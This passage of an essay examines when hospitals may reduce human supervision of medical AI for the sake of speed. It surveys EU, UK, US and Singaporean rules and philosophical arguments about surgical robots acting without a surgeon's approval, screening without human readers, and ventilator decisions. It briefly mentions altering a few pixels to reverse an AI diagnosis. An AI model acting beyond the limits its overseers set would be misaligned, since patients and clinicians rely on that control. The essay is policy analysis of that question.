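European patients already have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This would plausibly include an automated decision to send an emergency patient home. Software that drafts a note for a doctor to correct would fall outside the rule, because the draft is not a decision about the patient.

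The right has three exceptions. A fully automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Review then happens after the decision and only for people who ask for it, so it takes far less staff time than approving every decision in advance.

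Health data get extra protection under Article 22 of the GDPR. An automated decision may use them only if the patient has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Article 22 has no exception for emergencies, although elsewhere the GDPR allows a hospital to use health data to protect the life of a patient who can't consent. Read literally, Article 22 would stop software from deciding alone how to treat an unconscious patient who had not consented beforehand, unless a law provided for it, even if waiting for a doctor would harm her more than a mistake by the software.

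A signature isn't always enough to take a decision outside Article 22. European data protection authorities wrote in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. A court might treat a medical risk score the same way if doctors nearly always followed it, although the case was about loans, and doctors usually have information that isn't used to calculate the score.

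British law now uses almost the same words as the philosophers. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. A hospital's decisions could therefore count as solely automated even if each one carried a clinician's name. To show that they were, a patient would need evidence of how the clinician worked, such as how long she had each case open.

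### The American test of independent review

American device law addresses supervision indirectly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and since 2016 a federal statute has excluded some decision support software from that category. The exclusion depends partly on whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's final guidance on how it applies the statute.

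Software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines, and it must make recommendations to a health professional rather than to a patient. Finally, it must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

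Software that reads X-rays is therefore always a device, however carefully a radiologist checks it, but software that matches a patient's kidney disease to treatment guidelines may not be. To make independent review possible, the FDA (2026) recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software needs, how they built it and how well it did in tests. The output should show when data about the patient are missing or unexpected. The FDA also advises developers to avoid overloading the user and to put the information that matters most for the decision first, which should shorten the review.

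The FDA doesn't accept that software for urgent decisions can meet the review criterion, because a clinician "is unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis of the recommendation". It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations, when people can't properly consider other information. None of the other rules described here comes as close to the time condition for meaningful human control. The agency's examples show how much depends on urgency:

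| May escape regulation as a device | Remains a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke | Predicts that risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

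The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded urgent decisions under the criterion about recommendations, and critics objected that the statute contained no such limit. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the 2026 version moved the exclusion to the criterion about independent review. It fits better there, because a lack of time can make review fail. But the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", and the guidance sorts decisions by urgency without accounting for how long the review would take. A doctor who is warned that a patient might have a heart attack within 24 hours may well have ten minutes to read the evidence, while a triage nurse may not have two.

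Software that fails the test counts as a device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. A hospital may still be able to use it, and nobody has to approve each output. When clinicians have no time to check, the regulator does some of the checking in advance.

The test also leaves a large gap, because software passes if its developer intends it to make independent review possible, even if nobody reviews its recommendations. A clinic where doctors accept each recommendation in two seconds could be using software that Congress exempted because doctors can check it. The guidance is non-binding, although the four statutory criteria are binding.

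For some devices, such as the eye screening system IDx-DR, the FDA has gone further and accepted that no specialist need look at the result. When the agency authorised that system, FDA official Malvina Eydelman noted that about half of people with diabetes didn't get the recommended yearly eye examination, as MDedge's *FDA approves marketing retinal imaging device uses artificial intelligence* reports. She was treating the lack of a specialist as a problem for patients, which is the nearest the agency came to counting delay as a harm in that case.

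The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on 18 August asking for comments on how to regulate medical devices based on generative AI, the kind that writes text or holds a conversation. The paper proposes ranking risk on two scales, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One scale runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. The FDA would treat a device under continuous clinician supervision differently from one that acts alone.

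The agency also suggests evaluating such devices somewhat as medical schools and licensing bodies evaluate doctors, first by testing knowledge and safe behaviour and then by gathering evidence from realistic clinical conditions. For software that decides how urgently patients need care, the paper discusses the harm of sending too few people for urgent treatment as well as too many. Patients whom the software wrongly tells to wait suffer from delay, so the paper does consider delay here, but as an error by the software. The paper does not commit the FDA to any policy.

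### Decisions that only a person may make

American states can be stricter. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI to decide whether to pay for care. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide whether care is necessary, and that person must consider the patient's history, circumstances and own doctor's recommendation.

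It is less clear whether software may approve a request by itself. The ban mentions only denying, delaying and changing care, but the next sentence allows only a clinician to determine medical necessity. Letting software approve the easy requests would save reviewers a lot of time and is unlikely to harm those patients, since they would get the care their doctors requested.

California also limits how long the human decision may take. The part of the insurance code that the bill amended gives insurers up to five business days for an ordinary request once they have the information they need, and up to 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to her health. The law therefore requires a person to decide but treats delay as a harm. An insurer that receives more requests has to hire more reviewers or rush the ones it has, and the deadline doesn't prevent it from rushing them.

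In Britain, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require a clinical evaluation of every medical exposure to radiation, with a record of the result. A person with adequate training and the employer's authorisation must do the evaluation. Software can help that person, but it can't be authorised to do the evaluation itself. A British breast screening programme could therefore replace its second reader with software, as in the Swedish trial, but it couldn't leave a mammogram without any human reader. That would require a change in the regulations or a very loose interpretation of what it means for a person to evaluate an image.

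The British rule is less demanding than it sounds. The person need not be a radiologist, so a hospital can authorise a suitably trained ward doctor to evaluate some of the films she requests. The regulations also set no deadline, so a hospital could leave a film unevaluated for two weeks and still comply with them, though it might fail in its other duties to the patient. They apply only to ionising radiation, so they cover X-rays and CT scans but not MRI, ultrasound or photographs of the retina. That scope makes sense for a law meant to ensure that nobody receives radiation without benefit, but it is an odd way to decide which images need a human reader, because a tumour missed on an MRI scan is as dangerous as one missed on a CT scan.

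Doctors' organisations tend to ask for more than the law does. The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, said in 2025 that a physician should be kept in the loop when AI is used in medicine. This position has no legal force by itself, but national associations and licensing bodies may follow it.

The amount of work the position would create depends on what "in the loop" means. If a physician has to approve each output before it takes effect, the position rules out the kind of eye screening the FDA authorised and Utah's plan to renew prescriptions with only sample checks. Both might be acceptable if a physician only has to remain responsible for the patient's care and be able to overrule the software. The slogan appeals to people who hold either view, which may be why it is popular.

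### What Singapore's guidance leaves out

Singapore has a good deal of official guidance on medical AI, but it doesn't specify when hospitals may do without a human check. In *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026) compared a published list of ethical risks with four documents on AI or software devices and five codes of conduct for health professions such as doctors, nurses and pharmacists. None of the codes explicitly mentions the ethical use of AI. Under the health ministry's AI guidelines, hospitals should compare a tool's performance with how well the task was done before, but the guidelines include no method for judging whether full automation is appropriate.

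Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues want guidance on that. They write that requiring professionals to review every recommendation "could undermine the efficiency benefits of AI", and that full automation may be justifiable for some tasks. They also worry about review that is too light, because doctors who rely on AI may lose skills. They cite a study in which endoscopists who regularly used AI found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. One Singaporean hospital group has introduced "AI-free periods" to keep its staff in practice. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues would rather work out which skills need protecting than apply a blanket rule.

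Requiring professionals to document their reasons for overriding the AI can encourage over-reliance because agreeing then takes less effort, as in the example of the endocrinologist and the thyroid lump. A regulator could even out the effort by asking for a short reason in either case, though that would slow down every review.

The paper doesn't supply the criteria it calls for, and its recommendations are meant to start discussion. It mainly suggests that hospitals increase automation only when the benefits "clearly outweigh" the risks. Price's proposal that regulators test whether systems are safe with minimal supervision would require similar evidence. But the paper's suggestion puts the whole burden of proof on automation. A hospital that keeps a human check doesn't have to show that the errors it catches justify the delay, even when the delay could harm the patient.

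## When may human control be reduced for the sake of speed?

A hospital can justify reducing human control for the sake of speed if waiting would seriously harm patients, if people who understand the system have limited what it can do, and if the right decision doesn't depend on what the individual patient wants. Some emergencies meet all three conditions, but a decision to withdraw life-sustaining treatment doesn't, however busy the ward is. A shortage of supervisors can also justify less supervision, but hospitals and governments could easily misuse that argument.

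When nobody checks a machine's decision, what the patient loses depends on the purpose of the check. *On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships* (McCoy, Burkell and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons for involving people in a machine's decisions. People can make moral judgements, they can be held responsible, and they notice errors that the machine misses, especially in unusual cases. Better software weakens only the last reason. McCoy and colleagues call the moral reasons the "most technologically intractable".

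McCoy and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of human control. Designers have to build a way to monitor the system, and they may have to pause it so that a person can decide. That isn't worth doing for trivial decisions, such as those that networking equipment makes all day. McCoy and colleagues conclude, correctly, that the right balance depends on the context, but they don't say what to look for in it.

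### Emergencies

Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether waiting for a surgeon's approval is always compatible with beneficence, the doctor's duty to act for the patient's good. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Doctors should act for the patient's good.
2. In some emergencies, a robot could plan and carry out a task faster than a surgeon could approve it.
3. In those emergencies, waiting for approval would harm the patient more than the surgeon's check would help her.
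4. Doctors should therefore let the robot act without waiting.

Their milder proposal lets the robot's plan go ahead by default but gives the surgeon a short window in which to veto it. Short veto windows work badly for a reviewer with a long queue, but a surgeon at the operating table has no queue, so the window only needs to give her enough time to judge the plan.

Under the stronger proposal, the surgeon could not hold the robot back during certain tasks. The example is severe bleeding, such as from a burst aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery). A robot working from inside the blood vessel might stabilise the patient sooner than a surgeon could. Ficuciello and colleagues call this "restricted unconditional autonomy". It is restricted because the robot performs only a small part of an operation, and unconditional because the robot chooses and carries out its strategy without anyone's approval.

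They place it between level 3, at which a person approves the robot's strategy, and level 4, at which the robot performs a whole operation under supervision. A single scale can't rank the new level and level 4 properly, because a robot at the new level would do less of the operation but with less supervision. They describe these questions as "more speculative" than the rest of their article. In 2019 they knew of no surgical robot with this kind of autonomy, though they thought it less remote than levels 4 and 5.

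The argument is weakest in claiming that the check would do more harm than good. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that hospitals might grant this autonomy after comparing robots with human surgeons. That comparison can't test the claim, because a robot could stop bleeding faster than any surgeon and still make mistakes that a surgeon would spot in five seconds. The hospital needs to compare the robot acting alone with the same robot waiting for approval, as in the break-even rule. Ficuciello and colleagues add that future robots may perform procedures beyond any surgeon's ability, so there could be no human benchmark. A hospital could still compare patients who had those procedures with patients who had the existing treatment.

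The harm from waiting also varies between emergencies that look alike. Suppose a torn vessel loses 200 millilitres of blood a minute and the surgeon takes 30 seconds to approve the robot's plan. The patient loses another 100 millilitres, which most adults can tolerate. Inside the skull, where there is little room for extra blood, the same delay could cause brain damage.

Many emergencies also leave time for a human check before the robot is ready. A patient with a bleeding aneurysm usually needs a scan and an anaesthetic first, and the surgeon can study the scan and approve a plan in those minutes without delaying the operation. The argument for reducing human control is therefore strongest for sudden emergencies, such as a vessel tearing while the robot is already working.

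Ficuciello and colleagues think the surgeon loses control when the robot acts alone, because they hold that control requires time for an informed judgement before the robot acts. One could instead argue that she exercised control earlier.

The tracking and tracing conditions support the other answer. A robot that closes a vessel because the patient is bleeding, and would otherwise have left it alone, responds to the relevant reason. If the surgeon who switched on this mode understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it, someone can answer for the result. The people who set the robot's limits have then exercised control in advance, as doctors do when they program an implanted defibrillator.

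Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) would probably side with Ficuciello and colleagues. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, they hold that meaningful human control concerns whether using a system is appropriate for this patient, which a clinician can judge only in her encounter with the patient. Limits that a manufacturer sets for everyone can't satisfy that requirement.

The two views are easier to reconcile if the surgeon decides for each patient, before a planned operation, whether the robot may act without asking her if a vessel tears. She can explain this mode to the patient, find out whether they object, and switch it on or off. Ficuciello and colleagues think that, to consent properly, patients may need to know about the surgeon's power to override a robot, especially while there are few reliable statistics about its behaviour. Patients who are told about that power should probably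 also be told when she won't have it.

This arrangement isn't available for an unconscious stranger who arrives by ambulance. She may have refused this kind of treatment in advance, and a robot that doesn't know this will quickly and wrongly treat her. But a surgeon might not know either, and doctors already treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would want to live. An approval rule also helps only if someone is there to approve, and Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) observe in their law article *Humans in the Loop* that the human supervisor may be absent at the crucial moment.

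### Patients who have no supervisor

An emergency is over in minutes or hours, but a region can lack specialists for decades. This gives rise to an argument from justice:

1. Supervisors are scarcest where patients are poor or live far from a hospital.
2. If a person must approve every output, many of those patients will wait a long time or get no care.
3. A system that acts alone would serve them better than the care they get now.
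4. It is therefore unjust to insist on approval in those places.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 people in a rural district have a treatable disease, and a visiting specialist has time to check 200 test results. If she must approve every result, about 10 of the 50 will get treatment. Software that acts alone and detects 90% of cases would get 45 of them treated. A rich city with enough specialists to check every result might find 48 out of 50. The district's patients would be worse off than the city's, but requiring a specialist to approve every result, as the city does, would leave about 35 more of them untreated.

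A similar argument has been made about explanations. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a 2024 review of reasons for and against requiring decision-support software to be explainable, describes a proposal by Kempt and colleagues. They suggest that where experts are scarce, better access to care may justify adapting the standard of explanation to local conditions until people there have equal access to experts. The time limit matters because a government that can buy cheap unsupervised software has less reason to train specialists, so a temporary standard could easily become permanent.

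Patients in such a place also lose more when the software is wrong. The hospital dropped the check because it lacked specialists, so few people will be there to notice the mistake later or treat the consequences. The software may also be wrong more often there, like the pneumonia system that failed outside the hospital that developed it. The claim that unsupervised care would be better than current care therefore needs evidence from the patients who would receive it, not just a good result in a university hospital.

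Even a good system might not reach these patients. According to Ficuciello and colleagues, Yip and Das argued in 2017 that fully autonomous surgical robots could bring high-quality surgery to remote areas. Ficuciello and colleagues reply that the robots might be so expensive that they would be used only for the affluent and for people with no other option, such as astronauts and soldiers wounded in enemy territory. This is the opposite of the fear that the poor will be left with care from machines, and it applies more to robots than to software, which is cheap to copy.

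Requiring supervision can also prevent patients who have no specialist nearby from benefiting from a surgical robot. More of these patients will need microsurgery as populations age and diabetes spreads. But if only experts can supervise a robot that joins tiny vessels, a town without an expert gains nothing by buying the robot. Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether training could make less experienced surgeons good enough supervisors.

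That seems the most promising way to extend care without giving up control, because supervising a join may take less skill than sewing one. But a supervisor who can spot a bad stitch and can't repair it will still need help, so a hospital should test whether she can do both before it lets her work without an expert present.

### The case for keeping a person

Omeljančiuk and colleagues base their defence of human judgement on the work of Edmund Pellegrino, a physician and philosopher. He held that a clinician must answer three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help with the diagnosis and list the treatments. The last question also involves the patient's values and circumstances, and Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that only a clinician can answer it, in conversation with the patient.

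Part of their reason is that predicting a treatment's success doesn't justify giving it. Software may correctly predict that a treatment works for 70% of similar patients, but someone still has to judge whether this patient should have it. They also think that the response to a suffering person should come from someone who can recognise the suffering and take responsibility for helping. They think larger datasets won't fix this, because the software lacks moral agency rather than accuracy.

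They anticipate the objection that doctors are also biased, get tired and make mistakes. They reply that when a hospital introduces AI, these weaknesses return as a tendency to rely on it too much. They also accept that a clinician fails in her professional duty if she refuses without justification to use a tool that has been shown to reduce errors. But that duty only requires her to consult the tool, not to defer to it.

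Of their five requirements for meaningful human control, the ban on forced automation bears most on speed. Clinicians should find it as easy to depart from the system's output as to accept it. A program for reading images breaks this rule if it moves to the next case as soon as the radiologist agrees but requires a written reason when she disagrees. A hospital also breaks it by making doctors accept AI-written notes unread to save time. Clinicians should also be protected from penalties when they depart from an output for a good reason. If a demand for efficiency conflicts with the clinician's ability to act as a moral agent, the demand "must yield".

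This is a strong argument against a hospital that speeds up a ward by taking away doctors' time to think, but a weaker one against speed that benefits patients. Omeljančiuk and colleagues attribute the pressure for speed to institutional and technical demands, such as cutting costs, but the person who wants a faster decision may be the next patient in the queue. A clinician who protects her time with one patient is also deciding how long others wait, and that decision needs its own moral justification.

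Their argument is also stronger for some outputs than for others. Whether to prescribe a strong painkiller can depend on the patient's job, fears and past addiction, but the right treatment for a torn artery almost never depends on such things. Omeljančiuk and colleagues themselves hope that AI can return time to the patient, and letting software handle outputs that involve no real choice would be one way to do that.

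Verdicchio and Perin (2022) argue in *When Doctors and AI Interact* that a responsible agent needs both autonomy and sentience. Autonomy is the normal ability to deliberate and be guided by rules. Sentience includes awareness of a decision as one's own, which software lacks. People hold each other responsible partly to prevent further harm and to express disapproval, and blaming a program would do neither. A hospital can suspend, reprogram or destroy a dangerous system, but people have to answer for what it did.

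They then test four arguments against full automation in medicine and find two inconclusive. One is that AI learns from data collected by fallible people, but some systems already seem more accurate than trained professionals. The other is that medicine is partly an art that needs intuition and creativity. But they note that AlphaGo, a program that beat a champion at the board game Go, made a move nobody expected, so surprising solutions don't clearly require a human.

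The two arguments they accept concern security and opacity. An attacker can reverse the software's diagnosis by changing a few pixels in a medical image, too few for a person to notice. A radiologist who reads the image herself wouldn't be fooled, even if she didn't know about the attack, but one who only checks whether the software's answer looks plausible might be. Opacity matters because patients have a right to an explanation before they consent to treatment, and a doctor can't explain a diagnosis if nobody knows how the software reached it.

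Verdicchio and Perin propose a "principle of confidence", which people already follow when they drive or work in a surgical team. Each person may assume that the others are doing their jobs unless there are clear signs that they aren't. A doctor could likewise trust a certified system without checking every output, but would have a duty to contradict it when something looked wrong.

They recognise that a doctor may have to examine the output to notice a mistake, which is the task the principle was meant to spare her. They suggest that she should investigate when the outputs become very different from what she is used to. The heart-sound experiment gives little reason to think this would work, since few participants mentioned the AI's decline until the researchers asked.

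The principle also doesn't extend to opaque systems. Verdicchio and Perin think it may be better for a doctor using one to reach her own diagnosis, whether or not she sees signs of a malfunction. Many programs that read medical images are opaque, so this exception would remove most of the time saving.

Responsibility is a good reason for a hospital to name someone who will answer for an unsupervised system. Verdicchio and Perin list the many people who could have caused a missed diagnosis in one brain-imaging project, from the maker of the scanner to the researchers who chose which measurements to use. The patient has usually met only the clinician. If a hospital removes the clinician from the process, it should tell the patient who has taken the clinician's place.

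### Slowness as a safeguard

Crootof and colleagues recognise "friction" as a role for a human in the loop, meaning that the person is there to slow decisions down. But they also warn that combining people and algorithms can produce "the worst of both worlds", for instance when slow people hold up a fast system.

Delay can improve a decision even when the reviewer finds no error. A patient who agrees to an amputation on Monday may feel differently on Wednesday, and a relative may arrive with information that nobody had thought to ask for. The break-even rule treats those two days only as a loss. Slow review also limits how much harm an organisation can do at once. An insurer's software could refuse 10,000 treatments in an afternoon, but a doctor who has to consider each refusal can't. This limit may be the most useful effect of California's rule that only a clinician may refuse care as medically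 unnecessary.

As with slow AI, this works only if the patient is reasonably safe while she waits and someone uses the time. It also matters which decision the hospital slows down. If both approvals and refusals of treatment have to wait for a person, patients who need help wait too. Software could approve treatment immediately and send every proposed refusal to a clinician, so that the delay protects patients rather than saving money. A wrong approval can also do harm, so this approach suits safe treatments better than risky ones.

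A hospital that wants its supervisor to slow decisions down should tell her so. If she believes her job is to catch errors, she will reasonably hurry through cases where she sees none. Crootof and colleagues find that regulators often add a person to an automated system without addressing the known problems with doing so, and that a person added carelessly is likely to be ineffective or even make matters worse.

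### What patients and the public want

There is little research on how much supervision patients want, but some people think it should depend on the stakes. For *Cautious optimism*, researchers questioned 20 people in the UK, 17 of whom identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. Participants were happier for AI to schedule appointments than to deal with patients. One thought it could make some single decisions without human oversight. Others wanted a health professional to review its recommendations before anyone made a decision about the patient.

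One participant didn't want to learn of a serious diagnosis such as cancer from an AI-generated report, because it would cause more distress. This objection would remain even if the software were perfectly accurate. The patient needs a person to spend time supporting them, and a hospital that counted only the errors a doctor catches would undervalue that time.

Fifteen of the 20 participants named unequal access as a significant harm. Most of their worries were about medical AI excluding people because they couldn't afford it, were old, or spoke with an accent. But one participant thought that good, trustworthy systems could fill gaps in the health service and make it fairer. These answers support both sides of the argument from justice, since people may miss out on the technology or be left with nothing else.

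Another participant wanted to be able to opt in or out of medical AI at any time. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want doctors to tell patients about the AI, but they don't think a patient's right to refuse treatment should limit the doctor's choice of tools. On their view, a patient could ask for an instant automated answer, or ask to wait a month to avoid one, but couldn't insist on either.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, a 2021 report on two citizens' juries, gives some reason to doubt Verdicchio and Perin's view. Jurors were more willing to give up explanations for accuracy when the AI dealt with strokes or kidney transplants than when it was used outside health care, so patients may not want an absolute right to an explanation. The witnesses may have influenced this result. Those for the health scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney, while those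 for the other scenarios used the systems or worked in criminal justice. And a patient who can do without an explanation may still want a doctor to make the decision.

Matching supervision to the stakes is a sensible rule for most of medicine, but it gives no clear answer in an emergency. The stakes are highest then, which justifies more supervision, but any delay this causes is also most harmful.

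### A vessel, an image and a ventilator

When a vessel tears during surgery, the decision to reduce human control should rest on beneficence. Nearly every patient wants the bleeding to stop, so the surgeon has little to deliberate about, and delay may do irreversible harm. If trials show that patients do better when the robot doesn't wait for the surgeon, she should let it act alone on that task. She should still be able to switch this mode off beforehand, and she should take over again as soon as the bleeding is under control, because the next steps may involve a choice that needs deliberation. Without such evidence, the robot should wait for her.

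A screening image is less urgent, and what it shows doesn't depend on the patient's values. The decision to reduce human control depends on measured accuracy and justice. Where people would otherwise get no examination, software that has proved accurate on similar patients should be allowed to clear them without a doctor. A programme with enough radiologists has much less reason to remove its last human reader, because its patients already get their results and would save little time. In both settings, a person should tell a patient about a suspected cancer and discuss what to do next.

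Omeljančiuk and colleagues' argument is strongest when applied to the decision to withdraw treatment from a patient on a ventilator. Suppose software correctly predicts that two patients each have a 4% chance of leaving hospital alive. One has told her family that she would never want to live on machines. The other wants every chance, or wants to stay alive until her daughter's plane lands. The right decision is different for each patient, and a more accurate prediction wouldn't change that.

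Speed still matters in this case, since the patient may be suffering and someone else may need the bed. Those are reasons for the hospital to get a doctor and the family into a room within the hour, but not to let the software decide, because the patient can stay on the ventilator while people talk, and nobody can reverse the decision after she has died.
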